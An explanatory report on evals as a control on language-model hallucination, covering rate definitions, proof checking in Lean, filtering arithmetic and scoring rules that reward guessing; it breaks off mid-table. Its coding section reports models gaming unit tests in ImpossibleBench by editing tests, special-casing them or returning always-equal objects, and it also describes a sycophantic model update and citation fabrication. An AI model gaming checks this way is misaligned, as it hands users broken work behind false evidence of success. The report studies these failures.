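# Evals as a control on hallucination in language models

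## What hallucination, objectives and evals are

A language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time, each time predicting what is likely to follow. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Their prose is nearly always fluent, so a reader usually can't tell from the style whether a sentence is correct. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes asking a widely used chatbot for the title of co-author Adam Kalai's PhD dissertation and getting three different titles, all wrong. Developers and researchers call it hallucination when a model produces a plausible statement that is false or that its source material does not support.

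Many people who build products on language models think testing is the main defence against hallucination. They write down what a good answer looks like, collect questions, score the system's answers, and repeat the scoring whenever they change something. They call such a test an eval, short for evaluation.

### Two kinds of hallucination

Some hallucinations are false statements about the world. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that names Haruki Murakami as the winner of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which Jon Fosse won. The model was given no source document, so a grader can only check the answer against the facts.

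Others are claims that the supplied documents do not support. In a second example from Liu and colleagues, a model summarises an article about a company whose revenue of $2.1 billion fell short of the $2.3 billion analysts expected, and writes that the company exceeded expectations. A grader can identify this error using only the article. A summary that added a detail missing from the article would fail the same check. Whether the documents the model received support each claim is usually called groundedness.

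An answer can pass either check and fail the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives an example in which the supplied text dates Google's founding to 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is true but ungrounded. An answer of 2001 would have been grounded but false. Grounded but false answers also occur in ordinary use. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, discusses wrong answers that correctly summarised misinformation from the web, and does not count them as hallucinations. A team that tests only for groundedness will not catch errors that come from its own documents. That may be acceptable for a tool that summarises contracts, since the user wants to know what the contract contains, mistakes included, but it is not acceptable for a tool that gives medical advice.

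Research papers use the term "hallucination" inconsistently. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. Of these, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had.

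Definitions of hallucination differ on whether "I don't know" counts as one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, formally define a hallucination as any response outside the set of acceptable answers to a question. Read literally, this includes "I don't know" unless someone has added it to the set, and they concede that the definition also includes correct answers in unexpected wording. Kim and colleagues count only confident errors, which seems the better choice because a confident falsehood, unlike "I don't know", gives the user no reason to look elsewhere.

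### The parts of an eval

An eval has inputs, a criterion, a grader and an aggregate score. *Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) describes a simple one from Hamel Husain's work as a consultant on Lucy, an assistant that the software company Rechat makes for estate agents. One of Lucy's jobs is to turn requests, such as "listings with more than 3 bedrooms" under a certain price, into database queries. These requests are the inputs. The criterion is that the query should return the expected number of listings, which is one if exactly one property fits the request and zero if none does. The grader is a line of code that counts the results, and the aggregate score is the share of tests that pass. Rechat has hundreds of these tests. Husain adds that the pass rate need not be 100%, because how much failure to tolerate is a product decision.

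Developers also call the criterion an objective once they or a training process start adjusting the system to score well on it.

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares three kinds of grader. A program is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but it may reject a good answer that arrives in an unexpected form. Human experts set the standard for quality, but they are slow and expensive. A second language model, known as an LLM judge, can read far more free text than a team of experts could, but its scores vary from run to run and developers need to check them against human ones. No simple program can determine whether a summary is faithful to an article. For such cases, MIT Sloan Management Review's *The GenAI App Step You’re Skimping On* recommends an LLM judge but warns that the judge can hallucinate too.

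The criterion is harder to get right than it looks. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that two experts in the field, working separately, should reach the same verdict on the same output. Many tests don't meet this standard. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of computing tasks, found tasks that asked for a script without saying where to save it, while the grader checked only one location. Another eval marked Claude Opus 4.5 as failing when it found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result. Chance also affects results. A system that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time, so a single successful run is weak evidence of reliability.

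### From a score to fewer errors

Running an eval does not change the system. OpenAI had hallucination evals before 2025 but used them mostly to track progress rather than to stop a launch, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Eugene Yan's *An LLM-as-Judge Won't Save The Product* similarly argues that adding another metric won't fix a product unless a team reads the outputs, works out why they fail and changes something.

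An eval score can lead to fewer errors in five ways. Suppose a kitchen appliance maker runs a support chatbot that answers from its manuals.

1. Choosing between models. The firm puts the same 200 customer questions to two models and buys the one that gives fewer wrong answers.
2. Revising prompts or retrieval. (The prompt is the standing instruction to the model; retrieval is the search that fetches documents for it.) Most of the wrong answers turn out to concern one oven, because the search keeps fetching the manual for an older oven. An engineer fixes the search.
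3. Training. The developer scores thousands of practice answers against the manuals and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.
4. Blocking a release. A new version of the chatbot is friendlier but invents warranty terms more often, so the firm keeps the old one.
5. Filtering individual outputs. Before an answer reaches the customer, a program looks up every part number in the catalogue. If a number does not exist, the model has to try again.

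Practitioners report using all of these. Anthropic says that teams with evals can assess a new model in days, while teams without them need weeks. Rechat fixed some of Lucy's failures with further training after prompt changes had not worked, and Husain recommends reusing the same automatic checks to trigger retries in the running product. After the 2025 episode, OpenAI committed to treating hallucination as a reason to hold back a launch.

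Unlike the other routes, filtering can only use criteria that a grader can apply without a known good answer. Developers usually test on a golden set, a fixed collection of inputs with known good answers or properties, but a filter checks responses to new customer questions, which have no known good answers yet. A grader can still check whether a part number in the response exists, but it usually can't check whether the repair advice is right.

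### One set of answers, several hallucination rates

Saying that errors fell requires a rate, and "hallucination rate" has several meanings. Suppose a model is asked 100 questions and gets 60 right, gets 20 wrong, and responds "I don't know" to the other 20.

| Hallucination rate | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Per question | 20 / 100 | 20% |
| Per attempted answer | 20 / (60 + 20) | 25% |
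| Per non-correct response | 20 / (20 + 20) | 50% |

The per-question rate is the chance that a question gets a false answer. The rate per attempted answer is the chance that the model is wrong when it does answer. The last figure counts only the questions the model didn't get right, and is the share of those it answered falsely instead of abstaining. Accuracy, the share of all questions answered correctly, is 60% throughout.

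These rates can move in different directions. Suppose the developer improves the model so that it correctly answers 15 of the 20 questions it had abstained on, and nothing else changes. The tally becomes 75 right, 20 wrong and 5 abstentions. The rate per question is still 20%, but the rate per attempted answer drops from 25% to 21%, and the rate per non-correct response rises from 50% to 80%. The model is more useful and gives the same number of wrong answers as before, yet someone could truthfully report that its hallucination rate rose by more than half.

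People do confuse hallucination rates that have different denominators. The testing company Artificial Analysis, in *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, defines the rate as wrong answers divided by all non-correct responses, which include partly correct answers. A deeplearning.ai news item, *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, described the company's rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, and in the next sentence gave Gemini 3 Pro Preview 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so they can't both be shares of the same total. They are consistent under the company's definition, because the model missed 46% of the questions and gave a wrong answer to 88% of those, or about 40% of all questions.

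For longer answers, the denominator can also be the individual claim. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, one false claim makes the whole output a hallucination, so the rate per answer will normally be higher than the rate per claim. If each claim had a 2% chance of being false, independently of the rest, about 18% of ten-claim answers would contain at least one falsehood. Real errors are less evenly spread. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) tested ChatGPT, NotebookLM and other tools on the kind of document queries reporters make, and found hallucinations in 12 of 40 answers. The paper's percentages imply about 36 hallucinations, or three per affected answer. If those 36 had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 24 of the 40 answers. No fixed formula converts one rate into the other, so a headline such as "40% fewer hallucinations" means little unless its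 author gives the denominator.

### Gaming and Goodhart's law

The easiest way for a model to score perfectly on a hallucination eval is to respond "I don't know" to every question. Its hallucination rate is then zero, whether calculated per question or per non-correct response, but the model is useless. Raising a score without achieving what it was meant to measure is called gaming. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because training that rewards high scores reinforces whatever behaviour produces them.

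Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that once people start working to raise a measure, it becomes a worse guide to what they cared about. People choose a measure because it usually rises and falls with what they care about. It doesn't do so in every case, and sustained effort to raise the measure will favour the cases where it doesn't.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that trained an update of GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users also tend to like agreement, and the updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and their anger. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evals and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly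 off, but the company launched it anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. OpenAI suspects that the ratings were one of several changes that together caused the problem. The failure was flattery rather than hallucination, but the same mechanism could also encourage hallucination.

Testing both sides of a behaviour gives some protection. "One-sided evals create one-sided optimization", as Anthropic puts it, and for hallucination that means counting needless abstentions as well as false answers. The danger also depends on how the eval is used. Training optimizes the score over many thousands of steps, so the model learns to exploit any gap in the criterion. A firm that uses a private test once, to choose between two models, creates hardly any of this optimization pressure.

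### The claim and what would test it

This report examines the claim that the main way to control hallucination is to define exactly what counts as a good answer, test for it whenever the system changes, and act on the results. Husain comes close to this claim when he writes that unsuccessful AI products almost always share one root cause, the lack of a robust evaluation system. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) summarizes the advice in three steps: specify, measure, and improve. Anthropic, Yan, and MIT Sloan Management Review all recommend some version of this approach.

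These writers mean quality in general, which includes hallucination. Their evidence is mostly their own experience, and several have models, consulting or courses to sell. Husain's observation about failed products is also unpersuasive because it doesn't include how many products with good evals failed.

Some developers say that evals are unnecessary and cite Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as proof. Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evals together, called that stance misleading in a 2025 interview with Lenny's Newsletter. Anthropic's account partly supports both views. Claude Code began with quick changes based on feedback from staff and users, and Anthropic added evals later, first for narrow matters such as concision.

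A fall in wrong answers after a team acted on an eval would support the claim, if measured on questions the team had not used for tuning or, better still, in real use. The fall should not come merely from more abstentions. It should also be larger than the team would have got without the eval, which is the hardest part to show because teams seldom build the same product twice and new models often make fewer errors anyway. The claim would be weaker if the score improved while users met as many falsehoods as before, or if they met serious errors of a kind the criterion did not cover. It would also be weaker if switching to a newer model, with no eval to guide the choice, cut errors just as much.

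OpenAI's researchers argue in their work on why models hallucinate that a good hallucination eval has little effect while hundreds of other evals score accuracy alone and so reward guessing. If they are right, a developer can write an excellent criterion, test for it at every change, and still get a model that guesses, because the model's makers trained it to do well on those other evals.

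## Mathematics and code: answers a machine can check

A model that guesses does much less harm in mathematics and programming than in a chatbot, because a program can often check the guess before anyone relies on it. This program, called an exact checker, tests whether an output meets a formal criterion. A developer can let the model make thousands of suggestions, even if most are bad, and keep only those that pass. If testing controls hallucination anywhere, it should do so here, since the criterion is precise and the test runs on every output instead of a sample.

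### Propose, check, discard, retry

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) explains the method with a puzzle about graphs, which are sets of points, some of them joined by lines called edges. The goal is to draw as many edges as possible between 50 points without forming a triangle or a closed loop of four points. Finding a good graph is hard, but a short program can easily check one by counting its edges and looking for the forbidden shapes.

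The search runs as a loop:

1. A person supplies a simple program that builds a graph, and an evaluator, which is a second program that scores whatever graph comes out.
2. A language model receives some of the best programs so far and writes variations on them.
3. The computer runs each variation and the evaluator scores the result.
4. The best programs go into the pool for the next round, and the system discards the rest, including any that crash.

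The model can be wrong nearly every time. A bad suggestion wastes some computing time and then disappears.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch worked this way in 2023 and found new solutions to the cap set problem, which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. FunSearch rewrote one function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of suggestions from its model. AlphaEvolve, its 2025 successor, rewrites whole files and can work with thousands. The programs AlphaEvolve writes often search for a mathematical object instead of building it directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and is scored by the best object it finds, so one slow call to the language model can start a fast search through millions of candidates.

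Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve 67 mathematical problems. It rediscovered the best known solution to most of them and improved on several. The researchers also report failures and concede that experts using older methods could probably have matched some of the improvements.

An evaluator's score covers only the objects it scored. This matters when AlphaEvolve writes a program meant to work for every size of a problem, because the evaluator can only try a range of sizes. For one such construction, the researchers gave AlphaEvolve's program to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which proved that the construction was correct. Another Google system, AlphaProof, then rewrote the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics.

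### Proofs in Lean

A Lean file contains definitions, the statement of a theorem and a proof. A small program called the kernel checks every step of the proof against the rules of logic and rejects the whole proof if any step does not follow. Mathematicians normally leave out steps that their readers can fill in, but Lean needs all of them. That used to make formal proofs extremely laborious. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on stacking spheres took about 20 working years.

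Language models have made formal proofs faster to write. In 2026, Anthropic had dozens of Claude agents write a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days. They produced 13 million lines of code and proved 30,300 theorems, of which the final proof uses 29,500. By November the same job took 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. The agents could work this fast because Lean checked each step, so a mathematician didn't have to. Lean rejects a false step however convincing it sounds, and the agent can then revise its proof and try again.

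In October 2026 an OpenAI model proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, without a known proof to guide it. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, two central problems of analysis, in every dimension. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof a day later and published both. Lean's acceptance guarantees that the formal theorem follows from its definitions and Lean's basic axioms. This rules out the typical mathematical hallucination, a plausible but false step buried in a long argument. It doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is clear or properly credits earlier work. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data".

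Anthropic's November 2026 results on lattice cryptography show that a checked theorem can be far from the conclusion people draw from it. Lattice systems are a leading type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic published four papers with Lean proofs, and the most prominent result is a new quantum attack on certain lattice problems. The security of the affected systems would grow much more slowly than cryptographers had believed if engineers scaled them up in a particular way.

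Lean can't check whether anyone's data is at risk, so a panel of outside cryptographers estimated how much computation the attack would need. Even 2^1000 quantum operations would fall far short of breaking the smallest versions of the current US standards, according to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). Yet news coverage described the work as cracking advanced encryption, as the computer scientist Richard DeMillo noted in Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026). A chatbot summarising the papers could make the same mistake, and a proof checker would not catch it.

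### The arithmetic of filtering

Suppose that a share p of a model's attempts is right, and that the checker accepts all of these along with a share f of the wrong ones. The wrong share of the accepted outputs is then

(1 − p)f / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model makes 10,000 attempts, of which p = 1% are right, and the checker accepts f = 1% of the wrong ones. The checker accepts the 100 right attempts and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of what it accepts is wrong, even though it rejects 99% of the wrong attempts. If f = 0, everything it accepts is right, however bad the model is.

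| Share of attempts that are right | Wrong share if f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 91% | 50% | 9% | 0% |
| 10% | 47% | 8% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 50% | 9% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |

Low values of p are realistic for hard problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI tried its model on about 4,000 open problems, released results on 372 and counted 63% of those as full solutions, which is about 6% of the problems tried. If 6% of attempts were right, a checker with f = 1% would leave about 14% of the accepted proofs wrong.

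The formula assumes that the checker accepts every right attempt. Lean does not, because it rejects a sound argument until someone has written out all the steps. When f = 0, rejecting right attempts only reduces the number of usable results. When f is above 0, it also raises the share of accepted attempts that are wrong. If p and f are both 1% and the checker accepts only half of the right attempts, that share rises from a half to two thirds.

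Retrying makes a small f, the rate at which a checker accepts wrong answers, more dangerous. When a problem has no right answer, every attempt that passes is wrong. A checker with f = 1% has a 63% chance of accepting at least one of 100 independent wrong attempts. Any system that retries until something passes runs this risk, and the risk is worse when the checker is a language model.

Lean's f is very small but not zero. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. Lean's creator explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) that the kernel had skipped a check on one kind of definition. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour after receiving the bug report.

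The false disproof had also passed an approximately week-old version of nanoda, an independently written checker for Lean proofs, which had a different bug. If two checkers each let through 1% of wrong proofs and their mistakes were independent, together they would let through only 0.01%. But a model that keeps trying can end up with a proof that gets past both. This proof had exactly the sort of expression that the old nanoda accepted in the spot that Lean ignored. A second checker is still worth having. When an OpenAI researcher used an AI system to look for more mistakes in the Lean kernel, nanoda caught every one the system found, according to de Moura.

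### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean checks a proof against a formal statement. Somebody still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It states that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ does not equal cⁿ. The statement is false because Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. This kind of slip is fairly harmless, because the person trying to prove the theorem gets stuck and notices.

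A slip that makes the theorem easier is worse. *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) deliberately builds one from Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The altered version replaces the equation with a requirement that the sum of the primes minus the even number be zero, and it uses a subtraction that stops at zero instead of going negative. Under that rule 3 + 3 − 20 is zero, so the primes 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20, and for every other even number from 6 upwards. The proof passed all six kernel checks in an online Lean tool. Among 999,998 even numbers, the pair was a false solution for every one except 6. One deliberate example doesn't show how often this happens by accident, but it does show that adding more kernels doesn't help, because they all check the same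 wrong statement.

Xena counts 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's mathematics release of October 2026 and estimates that in about 38 of them (13%), the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but readers could wrongly assume that Lean code means the main result has been checked.

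By mid-November OpenAI had withdrawn three papers from the same release because of a sign error. None of the three had Lean code, which is what one would expect if the checker works. This is weak evidence, though, because few people had examined the other papers closely and the results with Lean code may have been the easier ones.

A paper can contain claims that Lean never checked, even when its main theorem has been formally proved. In December 2026 OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which held that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere is also equivalent to it in a stricter, smooth sense. Lean accepted a proof that a counterexample exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six papers also claim that there are infinitely many counterexamples, but GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What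 did Lean check?* (2026) points out that the Lean proof does not cover this claim. The lead paper also reaches its counterexample by a different argument from the Lean proof, so mathematicians still have to check that argument themselves.

In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) make a similar complaint about OpenAI's result on the equations of fluid flow, arguing that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. Such a mismatch means that a mathematician who reads the written version can't rely on Lean to have checked it, but it is no objection to the formal theorem, which needs only one valid proof. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns the worst case and doesn't show how often a careful translation of an ordinary paper goes wrong.

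A partial remedy is to set the theorem statement before the model starts. Lean's Comparator tool takes one file with the theorem to prove, another with the proposed solution, and a list of the axioms the solution may use. This prevents a model from proving an easier theorem unnoticed. Comparator can't check whether the person who wrote the first file stated the theorem correctly, and Karazoupis's misleading theorem passed an online version of the tool.

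Even reading the statement can be a lot of work. The AI company Axiom produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Defining the theorem's terms takes about 5,600 lines of code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom proved it. That is reasonable for a theorem mathematicians already believe, since a random mistake would probably have made the statement false and therefore unprovable. The argument is weaker for a new result, because nobody knows in advance what should be provable.

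### Loopholes in numerical scores

A numerical evaluator can be easier to fool than a proof checker, because its formula may give a high score to an invalid answer. In the 50-point graph problem, a programmer might score each graph by its number of edges, minus 100 points if it contains a forbidden shape. The best legal graph has 175 edges. A graph that joins every point to every other has 1,225 edges and is full of forbidden triangles, but it scores 1,125. A search guided by this score will end up with the useless graph, even though the evaluator works exactly as written.

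The programmer could give every illegal graph a score of zero. That closes the loophole, but a graph with one stray triangle then scores the same as a graph with many, so the search can't favor the one that is nearly legal. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does best when the score is smooth enough to climb in small steps, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. A score that guides the search well may therefore be a poor final test. One solution is to use a score that gives partial credit during the search and a strict check on the winner.

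Allowing for rounding errors creates another kind of loophole. Suppose an evaluator for packing discs into a square ignores overlaps smaller than a millionth of a unit. If an improvement in the seventh decimal place is enough to beat the record, a program can appear to beat it by letting the discs overlap slightly. An exact calculation at the end would expose the overlap.

Writing a good evaluator can take hours or months. Georgiev and colleagues usually needed a few hours at most to set up a problem. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering the hidden constraints and scores that led the system to valid solutions. The difference is probably that many scientific questions lack the built-in score of a question about the largest graph or the densest packing.

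Georgiev and colleagues concluded that the choice of verifier greatly affects the quality of the results. Terence Tao, one of the four researchers, argued more broadly in a 2026 lecture that the use of generative AI in mathematics is especially vulnerable to Goodhart's law because of the technology's lack of grounding and AI companies' financial incentives. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) quotes the lecture.

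### Passing unit tests without solving the task

Programmers check code with unit tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The comparison is exact, but it covers only those inputs. A program that just stored the expected results would pass the tests and be useless on any other input.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how readily language models take such shortcuts. They took two established sets of programming tasks, LiveCodeBench, which has short self-contained problems, and SWE-bench, which has repairs to real software projects, and changed the tests to contradict the written instructions. In one task the function should count certain numbers in a range and return 2, but the altered test passes only if it returns 3. Other tasks contain two tests that contradict each other. The models were instructed to follow the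 specification and not to modify the tests, so p in the filtering formula was zero and any pass was a cheat.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected result was wrong and 54% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with one wrong expected result. A passing test can therefore be poor evidence when a model is under strong pressure to pass it and can do so dishonestly. These rates are for 2025 models on tasks with no honest way to pass, so they don't show how often current models cheat on ordinary work.

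Some models edited the tests, against instructions. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer, or counted how many times the test had called the function and changed the answer accordingly. A more inventive trick was to return an object programmed to count as equal to anything, so that the test's comparison always succeeded. For the user, the effect is much like a hallucination, because the model presents a finished solution, with passing tests as apparent proof, that does not do what the user asked.

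Small changes to the prompt could make a large difference. On LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% under a strict one that told it to stop and explain any flawed test. Under the same strict prompt, o3, another OpenAI model, still cheated 33% of the time. Prompting helped much less on the harder SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 still cheated on 54%, compared with 66% under looser wording.

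Hiding the tests cut successful cheating to nearly zero, but the models also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the models from editing them, but didn't prevent the other ways of cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models submit several times and see which tests had failed, the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, but cheating on the contradictory ones also rose, from 33% to 38%. Repeated attempts with feedback are useful when the checker is exact, but they also give a model more chances to exploit flaws in an inexact one.

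Language models that looked for cheating in the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

Letting the models decline a task worked better for some of them. Zhong and colleagues let each model end a task by flagging it for a human, the programming equivalent of answering "I don't know". GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%, with only a small loss on solvable tasks. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less.

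## Short factual questions: how scoring rewards guessing

In the coding experiments, GPT-5 cheated far less once it could hand a task back to a person. Most factual tests discourage a model from admitting that it can't answer, because "I don't know" earns zero points, the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) that this scoring is a large part of why models still hallucinate. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and grew out of OpenAI's preprint of September 2025. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI.

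They argue that the first stage of training leaves a model prone to errors about rare facts, even if every training document is true. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in those cases. But developers select and tune models by their scores on tests where a guess can only help, so models keep guessing. They propose deducting points for wrong answers and telling the model how large the deduction is.

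### Errors on facts that follow no pattern

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. Later stages, known as post-training, turn the resulting base model into an assistant. Spelling follows rules, so a base model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word, but no rule predicts a person's birthday. OpenAI's researchers asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all of them wrong, because his birthday is in autumn and none of the dates were.

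Kalai and colleagues make the point precise by comparing writing with an easier task, telling valid statements from invalid ones. Assume that the training text contains no errors. Now build a test in which half the items are true statements of the kind found in that text, and the other half are falsehoods picked at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, the model's verdict is "valid" whenever that probability is above 1/|E|. Their theorem is

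error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, the misclassification rate is the share of its verdicts on the test that are wrong, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the cut-off and the share of the training text that does.

The factor of 2 comes from looking at both kinds of wrong verdict. One kind is a falsehood above the cut-off. Each makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it counts at least twice as much in the output. The other kind is a true statement that falls below the cut-off because the model gives it too little probability. If δ is small, the total probability the model puts below the cut-off is about right. The true statements there can account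 for at most |V|/|E| of it, so falsehoods get the rest.

Pretraining tends to make δ small because it rewards better predictions. If the model put too much or too little probability above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities down or up would improve its predictions.

If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, the model has no basis for choosing among the 365 dates. It can do no better than a coin toss on the validity test, and |V|/|E| is tiny, so the theorem puts the error rate close to 100%. Someone who picks a date at random is likewise wrong 364 times in 365.

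Kalai and colleagues estimate how often a base model will write about such people using a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of a sample made up of items that occur exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then about 20% of further statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays are not in the training text. A base model imitates its source, so it produces such statements at about the same rate and gets nearly all of them wrong.

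The share of facts seen exactly once is called the singleton rate, s. With N training examples and |E| wrong answers per question, the following holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The correction terms are not always small. With s = 20%, 364 wrong dates per person and δ = 0, the lower bound on the error rate is only about 8% for a million training examples, compared with 18% for 100 million.

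In its supplement, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* constructs an algorithm that memorises every fact it sees, even once, and still has an error rate close to s. All its errors concern facts it never saw, and the facts seen once only serve to estimate how many unseen facts there are. The result therefore doesn't imply that models get wrong the facts they saw only once. Training can't depend on answers that are missing from the data, so the proof can treat those answers as drawn at random after training has finished. Whatever the model's verdicts on them are, they will be right half the time on average.

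The result covers random, unrelated facts. It gives no bound for country capitals, which appear many times in the training data and which models rarely get wrong. It also doesn't explain invented references, one of the best-known kinds of hallucination. Books and papers are usually mentioned in several places, so their singleton rate should be low. Kalai and colleagues suggest a separate explanation, which may be right, that a neural network is a poor way to store a list of titles.

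The theorem also doesn't settle what counts as true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a 2024 forerunner by Kalai and Vempala defined a fact as anything the source of the training text could produce, so a true statement outside that source counted as a hallucination. The newer version assumes that statements have already been divided into valid and false ones.

### Why a guess never scores less

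Suppose a grader awards 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including abstaining. A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point if it guesses a date. Over 3,650 such questions, guessing earns about 10 points and produces about 3,640 false answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, abstaining is never the best response if some answer could be right, whatever the model believes.

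"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also reviewed ten well-known evals from four leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". These include SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real user requests on a scale from 1 to 10. Its rubric assigns 5 or 6 to a fair reply with flaws such as hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to one that doesn't help the user, so "I don't know" may score below an answer with invented facts.

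### Do scores make models guess?

Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose data, architectures and training methods that raise these scores. But showing that the scores cause models to guess would require training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules, which they did not do.

Accuracy leaderboards put pressure on developers to reward guessing, but developers can resist it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its older o4-mini was slightly more accurate on a prominent factual eval, because GPT-5-mini gave far fewer wrong answers. Anthropic has reported a "net score" that subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and the public ranking AA-Omniscience also penalises errors.

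Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, comes closer to a test. The study put 900 questions on case law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. The rate of citation fabrication was 4.8% for base models and 56.7% for post-trained models. Asking for citations made fabrication much more common in post-trained models but not in base models. Asking only for a longer answer had a smaller effect.

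This fits the idea that post-training teaches models to produce whatever looks like a good answer. But Naboulsi also predicted that the rise would be concentrated where fabrication is most tempting, and it wasn't. Obedience could also explain the results, since a model that has learned to do what users ask will supply citations on request. Naboulsi's verdict is "possibly, but not proven", and proof would require an experiment that changes the reward during training. The study is about post-training in general rather than accuracy leaderboards, so it supports this step of the argument only indirectly.

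### Error penalties and confidence thresholds

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can expect

p − (1 − p)L

points from giving it. Answering beats abstaining when this is above zero, so when p(1 + L) > L, or

p > L/(1 + L)

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. For L = 1 it is 1/2, for L = 3 it is 3/4, and for L = 9 it is 9/10. (OpenAI's preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

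| Penalty L | Answer if the chance of being right is above | Expected score at 60% | At 80% | At 95% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
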